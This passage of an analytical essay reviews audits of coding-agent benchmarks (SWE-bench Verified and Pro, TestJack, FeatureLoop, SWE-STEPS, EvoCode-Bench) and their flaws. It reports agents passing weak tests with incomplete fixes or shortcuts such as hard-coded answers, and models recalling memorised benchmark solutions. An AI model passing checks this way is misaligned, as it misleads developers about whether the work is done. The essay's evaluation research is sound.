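Google has published a comparable report on a much larger migration. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adapted software written for x86 processors to run on Arm as well. Engineers had marked the relevant commits with a keyword, so the researchers could collect all 38,156 without guessing which belonged to the migration. About 84% of these commits mainly changed build and configuration files, and only about 1% adapted the program code itself. The migration at Microsoft was similarly varied, but Microsoft's paper gives no such breakdown.

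To test an AI agent, Christopher and colleagues undid past commits and checked whether the agent could make the software build and pass its tests again. They used only commits that they could undo cleanly and that had a build or test to run, which left 245, or 0.6% of the total. The agent, which used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded on 30%. The researchers call the results "directional". A test might miss an incorrect fix, and later commits still in the code might have made a task easier than it was for the original developer. By using tests, Google could accept solutions that differed from the original, but the tests covered only a small part of the migration.

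Meta's experience comes closest to showing that a company can't keep a benchmark fixed. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built 132 tasks from developers' requests to a coding assistant, and five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. They excluded any code change that came from more than one conversation with the assistant, to avoid some of the ambiguity of mixed changes. They could not preserve the old software environments, because some of Meta's tools expire after 30 to 365 days and some of the indexes needed to build the code expire within days or weeks.

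Jha and colleagues therefore start from the current code and undo one past change to create each task. As developers keep editing the same files, more of these changes become impossible to undo cleanly, so a frozen set would gradually lose tasks. The researchers rebuild the set periodically for this reason, but they don't report how quickly it would shrink. This cause differs from the one in Saxena and colleagues' argument, because a task at Meta can become unusable even if the requirement behind it has stayed the same.

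## Audits of SWE-bench tasks and tests

A task can also be faulty when it is released. In 2026, OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-bench Pro for such faults, and both times it advised against using the benchmark.

### Hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified

For the first audit, published in February, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the request.

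That percentage applies only to the 138 audited tasks. The 82 tasks it represents are about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The audited tasks were more likely than the rest to have tests that reject correct work, because they were selected from those o3 kept failing. The 16% is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Few of those probably have unfair tests, because o3 kept passing them, but some may have tests that are too easy. Even the minimum is higher than the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

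In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests depend on details of how the developer wrote the fix. One such task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complained that its diagram-drawing program ignored type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the user's request. An agent that puts the same logic in a function with a different name fails with an import error, even if its diagrams are correct.

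In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the request doesn't mention. The mathematics library SymPy has a function that finds every x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, although both remainders are then zero. The developer fixed this bug and two others in the same function, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives only the report about zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had assorted problems.

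OpenAI describes the 82 flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. Claude Opus 5 has since solved at least 67 of them, since it failed only 15 tasks in the whole benchmark. Some of the flaws were probably less serious than the reviewers thought, because a good programmer may guess a likely function name or notice a neighbouring bug. The model may also have seen some of the fixes before.

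### Evidence that models had seen the fixes

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, although the agent was working on a snapshot from before that release.

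OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had each task's request, tests and reference patch, and it could vary its questions over 15 turns. Another model graded how much each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away itself.

All three models recalled details of at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the new pattern that Django uses to check usernames. Claude quoted word for word a code comment that a patch had removed. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Many programmers could guess the fix from that hint, but GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, which is in the reference patch and not in the hint.

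This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. It is much weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall or how many points contamination added. A model that recites a patch under persistent questioning may not use that memory when it works on the task, although the `edit_only` case suggests that GPT-5.2 sometimes did. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since newer models also do better on fresh tasks.

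Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public data makes the benchmark invalid, noting that scores started near zero. This is a fair point about early models, since Claude 2 solved hardly any of the original tasks even though many of the fixes had been on GitHub for years. It is less convincing for models trained after the benchmark became famous.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

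When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, an independent auditor who had used Claude to check 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks warned that Pro was much worse. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task required letting people with an invitation register without an email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

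In July, OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to its code and environment, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set.

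The two results aren't fully independent, because both reviews started from the same 286 tasks. Neither review looked closely at the other 445, so OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% could be too low. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to dislike the benchmark, as GPT-5.5 had scored well below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But others found similar problems, including a reviewer who checked the whole set and estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

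OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading request from the online library catalogue Open Library. The request specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

| Flaw | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Pylint: the tests import a function whose name is not in the request | Too low |
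| Underspecified request | SymPy: the tests cover two bugs that the request omits | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | Registration: no test leaves out the email address | Too high |
| Misleading request | Open Library: one space in the request, two in the test | Too low |

A model can score above 70% even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks can still be solved. Low-coverage tests make a task easier, because an incomplete fix can pass. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in the low-coverage category, and the engineers put 9.4% there.

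That explains only part of the high scores. If every task with one of the other three flaws were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 77% by the first review's figures and 75% by the engineers'. Claude Opus 5.5's reported score is 89.9%. If that score covers all 731 tasks, the model failed about 74 of them, so it must have passed at least 96 of the 170 tasks with these flaws in the first review, or 106 of the 180 in the engineers' count. An agent can pass such a task by following the conventions of the surrounding code and happening to choose the same details as the original developer, or by remembering the fix.

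Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because leaked solutions had also inflated some scores. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers wrote the tasks from scratch. The Decoder reports that the change raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points on the index, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. A company that chose the top agent on the index could have made a different choice a month later, even though neither product had changed.

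OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and didn't name a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent these problems. They added requirements to vague requests and had people check the tests for relevance and random failures. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute modified versions to share the code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The licences may have helped, because OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. The work on the requests and tests was evidently less successful.

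Scale AI, Deng and colleagues' company, released a second version of SWE-bench Pro on September 22, 2026, with 642 validated public tasks, according to the coding-tool vendor Morph. The public set shrank by 89 tasks, less than half the number that either review judged broken. Scale AI may have repaired some of the other tasks judged broken.

### New tests for answers that had already passed

An audit that starts from failed attempts will miss many low-coverage tests, because those tests let bad answers pass. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, therefore examined 4,487 attempts that had passed on five coding benchmarks. Their system, TestJack, checks each one as follows:

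1. An AI agent makes three copies of the repository: one with the submitted patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither.
2. It divides the request into separate requirements and notes which of them the benchmark's tests cover.
3. It searches the submitted patch for ordinary bugs, code that the tests never run, and shortcuts such as hard-coded answers.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test. It keeps the test only if the reference patch passes and the submitted patch fails.
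5. A second agent compares the new test with the request and rejects it if nobody asked for that behaviour.

If at least one new test survives, the attempt loses its pass. Written as a rule, a test t counts against a submitted patch s if

t checks a requirement in the request, t(reference patch) = pass, and t(s) = fail.

The first condition protects agents that solved the problem differently from the human developer. The second guards against mistakes in the new test.

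For example, one Pro task from the music server Navidrome was to record the image files available for each album, which requires a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol added the corresponding field to the program but never created the column, so the program had nowhere to save the information. Its solution still passed because the benchmark checks only that a folder scan finds a file called cover.jpg. TestJack's new test updates a temporary database and looks for the column. Some of Navidrome's existing tests would also have caught the mistake, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

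| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Rejected by TestJack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| Total | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 50.6% | 33.2% |

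Overall, TestJack rejected 34.4% of the passing attempts for violating a requirement that the request stated or implied. But 80% of the rejected attempts came from DeepSWE, the benchmark that Artificial Analysis chose to replace Pro. On the two SWE-bench sets together, TestJack rejected 18% of the passing attempts. All the attempts on those two sets came from GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, so the rate could differ for other models.

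Surprisingly, Pro does much worse than Verified, with 29.2% of passing attempts rejected against 7.6%. Pro's long requirement lists may be one reason. Snorkel AI shows a Pro request of 6,008 characters that names about 39 functions, variables and other pieces of code. Each extra requirement is another thing for an agent to get wrong, and the tests often don't check it. Some requirements describe the reference patch more than anything the user needs, so it isn't clear how many of the 219 rejected attempts would have caused trouble in practice, though the missing Navidrome column certainly would have.

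### When the reference patch is wrong

TestJack depends on the reference patch being correct. Yao and colleagues assume that the patch does everything the request requires and that the benchmark's tests require nothing more than the request, but either assumption can be wrong.

A Pro task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has a faulty reference patch. The developer accidentally made the "is not one of" rule behave exactly like "is one of", and the hidden test checks for the wrong result. If TestJack wrote a correct test for this rule, it would discard the test because the reference patch would fail it. An agent that made the same mistake would still pass. Such errors make TestJack too lenient, so they can't explain its high rejection rate.

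The second assumption matters more for the corrected success rates. TestJack examines only attempts that passed, so it cannot correct attempts that were wrongly failed. An agent that solved the Pylint task correctly with a differently named function still counts as a failure. OpenAI's audits suggest that such cases are common, at least on Pro. The fall from 50.6% to 33.2% reflects only the removal of wrongful passes, so the true success rate could be higher than 33.2%.

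Ambiguous requests can also make TestJack too strict. In one DeepSWE task, the request doesn't specify what a status flag should report when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 audited attempts handled this case differently from the reference patch and failed a new test. Yao and colleagues don't reject attempts over an unstated requirement if more than half of the models miss it. This rule seems reasonable, but it would excuse a real mistake that most models made.

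The results are sensitive to how TestJack is run. A cheaper version, which reuses each new test on the other attempts at the same task, rejected 1,863 attempts on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous requests. There is strong evidence that fixed tests accept many incomplete answers, especially where a missing feature is as obvious as the Navidrome column, but the exact share is uncertain.

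### Decisions missing from the request

Many of the mismatches between requests and tests come from the way developers work. SWE-bench's requests include only text written before the developer's first commit, but its tests come from the finished pull request. Between the two, the maintainers may have discussed the problem for weeks and changed their minds about the solution. OpenAI makes a similar point about SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks also come from what people wrote to each other during long exchanges.

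For example, in the scikit-learn task with the outdated deprecation warning, the user had only asked about an argument that did nothing, and never requested a warning. According to OpenAI, the project's developers settled on the warning's wording during the pull-request discussion, which the agent can't see, and the test requires that exact wording. In 2024, OpenAI had developers screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks. The developers flagged 38.3% for underspecified requests and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Those figures are on the high side because an objection from one of three reviewers was enough to flag a task.

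In a sense, the requirement had already changed by the time the developers finished the tests. An agent working on a SWE-bench task has only the old request and the code, and can't ask a colleague what was decided later, as an employee could.

The auditors looked for errors in the tasks as released, and most of those errors would exist even if the software projects had never changed again. None of the auditors gave an agent a revised requirement or compared its work before and after a change, so the audits do not test changing requirements.

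The errors can still look like ageing, because they can account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. In 2024, GPT-4o failed 334 of Verified's 500 tasks, so the 82 flawed tasks could explain at most a quarter of its failures. By early 2026, the best model failed only about 95 tasks, and the same 82 could in principle explain most of those failures.

Contamination grows with time. Many of the fixes were public before SWE-bench existed, and each new generation of models may also train on copies of the benchmark and discussions of its solutions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with a gap of 32 to 62.5%. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier.

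New or private tasks can reduce contamination, but they don't solve the problem of decisions missing from the request. A benchmark that a company builds from its own pull requests will probably have many of the same faults, because the company's developers also settle details in meetings and chat messages.

### Publishing the audit with the score

OpenAI published the overall results of its audits but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what Claude Opus 5.5, for example, would score on Pro without the broken tasks. Ganhotra, whose article the magazine *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish:

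- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any details that the tests require but the request leaves out
- what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score for the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

AI companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it noted next to the model's SWE-bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. But in the same announcement it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark, without disclosing anything about the tasks or how anyone had checked them. Ganhotra wants the rule to cover internal benchmarks too.

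The second score would be the most useful to a company choosing an agent. If two agents kept the same order on the clean tasks, the broken tasks would hardly matter to the decision. A company that builds its own benchmark should also record when someone last confirmed that each task's requirement still applied. Ganhotra's list doesn't include this.

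## Experiments in which requirements arrive in stages

Since the audits of SWE-bench, other researchers have let an agent finish one piece of work and then asked for more in the same code, which the auditors never did. These experiments test fairly directly whether a score based on single, complete requests predicts how well an agent handles requirements that keep arriving.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks from 34 public repositories in five programming languages. For each task, the finished software has to pass the same tests whether the agent received the requests together or one by one.

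### How FeatureLoop decides that a stage has passed

Each task starts from a real project at a recorded commit and develops one feature over two to eight stages. The idea comes from at least two public issues, but the requests, tests and reference solutions are new. AI agents drafted most of this material and people reviewed it. Separate agents wrote the tests and the reference solution, and neither could see the other's work. This separation should prevent faults like the unstated function name in the Pylint task.

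In FeatureLoop, a requirement never lapses. Let b equal 1 if the project's original behaviour still works and 0 if it doesn't. Let Z₁ equal 1 if the software passes the tests for the first requirement, Z₂ for the second, and so on. If each stage adds one requirement, the result of stage i is

Cᵢ = b × Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zᵢ

A single zero makes the product zero. The task counts as a success only if the product is 1 after the last stage.

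One of the tasks extends Excalidraw, an online whiteboard. Its first three stages ask for the following:

1. When the user selects a shape, a "Grow" menu appears.
2. Choosing an item from the menu adds one new shape and an arrow that connects it to the old one at both ends.
3. When the user drags either shape, the arrow finds a new route.

The table follows an invented run through these stages.

| After | Original behaviour | Menu | New shape | Rerouting | Result |
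|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Request 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Request 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the third request, arrows reroute correctly, but the agent's edit has detached new arrows at one end. The agent would still get full marks on a benchmark that tested only the latest request. The user reports the detached arrow, and the agent reattaches it but breaks the rerouting. After a second report, the agent gets both working. The agent would also have failed the stage if it had changed how Excalidraw treats arrows people draw by hand, since those worked before the task began.

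### One target, three ways of asking

Feng and colleagues ran 12 models on every task in three settings, a total of 2,196 runs. In the first setting, the agent got all the requirements upfront and had one session to meet them. In the second, it got the requirements in stages, with no feedback on its mistakes. In the third, it got them in stages, with up to two failure reports per stage. All the models used the Claude Code harness.

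| Model | All upfront | In stages | In stages with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

Every model scored higher when requirements arrived in stages than when they were all given upfront, and higher still with corrections. If the arrival of new requirements alone made the work hard, the upfront scores in the first column should have been the highest.

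But each new request also gave the staged agents another session in which to look at the code and perhaps notice an old mistake. Before sending a request, the evaluator ran the tests and asked only for what didn't already work, so a new request signaled that something was missing, even in the setting without failure reports. The 11-point gain from staging may come from smaller requests, extra sessions or these hints, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

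There was also no setting in which agents got the full specification and then corrections, so we can't tell whether staging still helps once an agent has a chance to fix its mistakes. The corrections raised the average number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per run by 47.2%.

### Why corrections so often fall short

When a request contained information that agents could not have known earlier, they implemented the new behaviour at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. They were much worse at repairing failed stages, only 15.4% of which passed in full after one or two corrections. Even when agents fixed the reported fault, another stated requirement was still unmet 20.9% of the time.

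Corrections raised overall success by more than 12 points even though so few stages recovered, probably partly because of the cumulative rule. If an agent can't fix the arrow at stage two, that fault also makes stages three to six fail, so one bug can count as five failed stages. An agent may also fix a fault at a later stage, which helps the final score but doesn't count toward the recovery rate.

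Of the requirements that the evaluator retested after they had passed, 11.4% failed a later test. Tasks end with about four groups of requirements on average. If three earlier groups each had an independent 11.4% chance of breaking, at least one would break in about 30% of tasks (1 − 0.886³). Breakages are probably not independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of tasks with corrections. V4 repaired about twice the share of failed stages, but V4.1 broke less of what already worked. A company whose developers test every change might be happy with either, but one that learns about breakages from customers should prefer V4.1.

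Feng and colleagues also read the failed runs and found that in 75.3% of them, the agent either hadn't checked the behaviour the user would see or had checked a stand-in for it. One agent, for example, tested an internal routine for merging data while the live service kept using the old code.

### Longer sequences and self-written code

Other experiments suggest that results decline as work accumulates. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-STEPS, a dataset of 168 sequences of 3 to 11 pull requests from the history of six Python projects. The main experiment tested five models in the OpenHands harness on 15 of these sequences, which contain 80 pull requests in total.

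The researchers also tested the agent in three settings. In the first, it handled each pull request separately and always started from the human developers' code, as in SWE-bench. In the second, it worked through the chain one pull request at a time and built on its own code. In the third, it received the whole chain as one long document. The table gives totals across the five models. A chain counts as complete only if the agent solved every pull request in it.

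| Setting | Pull requests solved | Complete chains |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, on human code | 217 of 400 (54%) | 8 of 75 |
| One at a time, on the agent's own code | 160 of 400 (40%) | 9 of 75 |
| All at once | 149 of 400 (37%) | 5 of 75 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell the most between the first two settings, from 66.25% to 43.75%. Shastry and colleagues conclude that isolated tasks inflate success rates by as much as 20 percentage points. However, the number of complete chains barely differed between those settings, though there were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

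Bad code from an earlier step isn't the only cause of the fall. Gemini 3 Pro, acting as a judge, classified 45 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures in the second setting and attributed 20 to the agent returning to an earlier request. In one case, the agent was supposed to fix a crash in pandas, a data-analysis library, but it mistook test output from two pull requests earlier for its current task and rewrote the old feature. An agent with a fresh conversation might have avoided this mistake even with the same code. Grading was also stricter in a chain, because the tests for earlier pull requests still had to pass.

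SWE-STEPS is only partly a test of closely connected changes, because only 48.7% of its chains contain pull requests that depend on one another. The rest consist of pull requests that are neighbours in the project's history.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts with an empty folder instead, so the agent has to build on its own design throughout. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. It then has to add support for two more languages, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and finally three further languages. If the agent has scattered Python-specific rules throughout the program, each new language requires a lot of rewriting.

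The agent keeps its files from one checkpoint to the next but loses the conversation, and it never sees the tests or their results. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). If we ignore the tests from earlier checkpoints, it passed at 55 (28.1%). At nearly half of those 55, something from an earlier checkpoint had broken or had never worked.

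These scores are low partly because the grading is strict. The tests include edge cases that the agent has to infer from the specification, and one missed case fails the checkpoint. The core tests cover what the specification explicitly mentions or shows, and GPT-5.5 passed them at 66.8% of checkpoints. Across all models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Later checkpoints may simply be harder, and the experiment has no version of them that starts from clean code for comparison.

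What SlopCodeBench adds to the other studies is a measure of how the code itself changes. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which grows with every branch. "Erosion" is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and two that each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%.

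Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. On average, their code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories. Asking the agents to write cleaner code made it cleaner at first but didn't slow the deterioration. These results don't prove that the code will be harder to change, though human developers dislike changing code like this.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison between agents building on their own code and agents starting from correct code. Its 26 tasks have 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 in all, and the agent keeps its files and conversation from round to round. For a second score, the evaluator replaces the agent's files with a correct reference version before each round, so earlier mistakes in the code don't carry over. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.7% from the reference code and 54.0% from its own,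 even though it had four attempts with its own code and one with the reference code. When agents started from the reference version, they passed 57% of the rounds they had failed in their own code.

### Release-sized changes in a single request

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests large changes but does not introduce them in stages. Each of its 48 tasks asks the agent to turn one release of a Python project into the next. The agent gets the release notes and the text of any linked issues and pull requests at the start. On average, the reference patch changes about 610 lines in 21 files, and a task has 874 tests.

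GPT-5 completed 20.83% of these tasks with the SWE-agent harness, compared with 65% of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 completed 22.92%, compared with 72.80%. These large gaps come from comparing two sets of tasks that differ in almost every way. The tasks that no model solved combined 14.84 pull requests on average, while the easiest group averaged 1.67, which suggests that size is an important reason for the low scores.

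The choice of harness also had a large effect. The latest version of the SWE-EVO paper names GPT-5.4 as the best model, at 25%, but its results show GLM-4.7 at 39.58% and GLM-5 at 37.50% with SWE-agent. With OpenHands, the same two models scored 4.17% and 8.33%. Because scores vary so much with the harness and the benchmark has only 48 tasks, SWE-EVO is a poor guide to which model is best.

### Why staging helps in one study and hurts in another

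Agents did better in FeatureLoop when requirements arrived in stages, but worse in SWE-STEPS and EvoCode-Bench when they had to build on earlier stages. These results seem to conflict mostly because the studies compare staged work with different baselines.

| Benchmark | Size of a task | Earlier code written by | Feedback on failures | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLoop | 2 to 8 stages in an existing project | People, then the agent | None, or two reports per stage | The same job all at once | Success rises from 40% to 52%, or 64% with corrections |
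| SWE-STEPS | 3 to 11 pull requests | People, then the agent | Test results, up to three rounds per pull request | Each pull request on human code | Success falls from 54% to 40% |
| EvoCode-Bench | 5 to 15 rounds | Mostly the agent | None, and a failure ends the run | Each round on reference code | Opus 4.7 falls from 77% to 54% |
| SlopCodeBench | 3 to 8 checkpoints from an empty folder | The agent | None | The same checkpoints without older tests | GPT-5.5 scores 15%, against 28% |
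| SWE-EVO | One release | People | No test results from the evaluator | Smaller tasks in SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.2 scores 23%, against 73% |

An agent that works on human code starts every request from correct code. FeatureLoop has no such setting. Its agents do the whole job either at once or in stages, and in both cases they have to work with their own mistakes. Staged work may be easier than doing everything at once but harder than starting each step from correct code.

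SWE-STEPS includes both comparisons, and its results fit this explanation. Agents solved 40% of the pull requests in stages, compared with 54% when working on human code and 37% when given everything upfront. The gap between 40% and 37% could be chance, and two of the five models did slightly better with everything upfront, but the result is not evidence against FeatureLoop.

A SWE-bench-style score is a closer match for a company whose developers review and repair each change before they ask for the next one, because the agent always starts from decent code. The lower scores from the staged experiments are more relevant when developers let the agent build on its own unreviewed work for days.

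EvoCode-Bench's scoring exaggerates the decline over time. When an agent fails a round, its run ends and it gets zero for every later round. An agent with a steady 90% chance of passing each round has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all 10, even though it hasn't become any worse. In the experiment, the average pass rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. The comparison with reference code is better evidence that an agent's own code causes trouble.

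Differences in feedback can't fully explain why the two papers' results conflict. FeatureLoop's agents did better with staged requirements even without failure reports, and SWE-STEPS gave agents their test results in every setting. The number of rounds may matter more. FeatureLoop's tasks end after about four groups of requirements, so they don't show what would happen after 15 rounds.

Research on chat models suggests the opposite of what FeatureLoop found. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban and colleagues, simulated more than 200,000 conversations and found that models did 39% worse on average when their instructions arrived over several messages than when they arrived together. But as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, those models had no tools, compiler messages or lasting files. A coding agent can inspect and run what it has built, which may be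 enough to prevent this drop in performance.

### Requirements that replace earlier ones

So far, almost every new requirement has been an addition. The online shop's switch to a 14-day refund window was different, because it would require an agent to find and remove the old behaviour and the evaluator to drop an old test.

FeatureLoop can't represent that change, because it keeps every earlier requirement in force to the end. SlopCodeBench likewise carries all its old tests forward. Both are good at catching accidental breakage, but they can't test whether an agent deliberately removes something. The few experiments that do test this are small.

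EvoCode-Bench has the clearest results. Every task includes at least one correction, which adjusts earlier behaviour, and one conflict, which overturns a basic assumption. In one task, the agent builds a program that processes data files and records a checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed. The table gives examples from that task and the average success rate for each kind of instruction in the early rounds across all tasks.

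| Kind of instruction | Example | Success in early rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Add a command that traces where data came from | 43.2% |
| Correction | Stop treating a scanned folder as a source of data | 31.9% |
| Conflict | Replace SHA-256 checksums in separate files with BLAKE2b checksums in one list | 25.0% |

The order is consistent with reversing a decision being harder than adding to it, but timing may explain some of the gap. A first round can only be an extension, since there is nothing yet to correct, and success fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3 regardless of the instruction. The difference between the three kinds of instruction also shrank in later rounds. Because a round can have more than one label, the conflict figure includes rounds that also asked for new features.

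When agents failed a conflict round in their own code, they could complete it from the reference code in 67.1% of cases, and for corrections the figure was 73.5%. So in most of these failures, the agent was able to make the change but failed because of the code it had already written.

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of old code by having the agent read the whole conversation before it writes any code. Each of the five tasks has several conversations that lead to the same final requirements. In a task about passwords and other secrets, for example, the program must raise an error if a required secret is missing but return a default value if an optional one is. One conversation states this directly, while another first asks for different behaviour and then replaces it with these requirements.

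Across 14 combinations of model and harness, the success rate was 78.8% when the request was direct, 81.1% when a later message replaced an earlier rule, and 80.3% when a later message cancelled a temporary one. This suggests that agents have little trouble working out which rule is current. That fits the results from EvoCode-Bench, where most of the difficulty came from the existing code.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that in 35 of 100 cases where an agent had succeeded with the direct request, it failed with at least one of four equivalent conversations. They take this as a sign that it matters how a conversation arrives at a requirement. But agents also vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten regardless of the wording would fail at least one of four further runs 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the time. The most common failure came from a conversation that merely repeated the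 request, which also makes chance a likely explanation. Running the direct request five times in each case would have shown whether chance explained the result.

A requirement can also change while the agent is still working. To test this, *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pauses an agent partway through a task and saves its files and history. The agent then continues twice from that saved state, once with the requirements unchanged and once with a change, so the two runs don't differ before the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones.

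Only ten of the 120 scenarios revise the goal itself. Most are about other things, such as changes to tools or to the running system. Another ten reveal a constraint the agent didn't know about. On those, 13 of the 17 systems never succeeded both with and without the change, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, had a paired score of 16.2%. The changed runs also have to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent kept other people's work, so the drop in scores isn't purely a loss of coding ability.

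### Simulated users who change their minds

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the user. The model breaks an ordinary SWE-bench task into smaller ones and chooses the next request after inspecting the agent's latest changes. The simulated user can be a nitpicker, a vague requester or a "Mind Changer", who is meant to reverse the goal halfway through.

In an early trial with 11 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved four for the nitpicker, four for the Mind Changer, three for the vague requester, and three when it got the original request in one message. It broke at least one existing test in five, four, five and two tasks respectively. More conversation may therefore lead the model to break existing tests more often, but a difference of two or three tasks is weak evidence.

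In the Mind Changer example that Brehme and colleagues describe, the user first asks for one way of fixing a bug in Astropy and then insists on another. The bug and the SWE-bench tests stay the same, so the Mind Changer doesn't really test a reversed requirement either. The user is more like a developer with strong opinions about the code than a company that has changed its rules.

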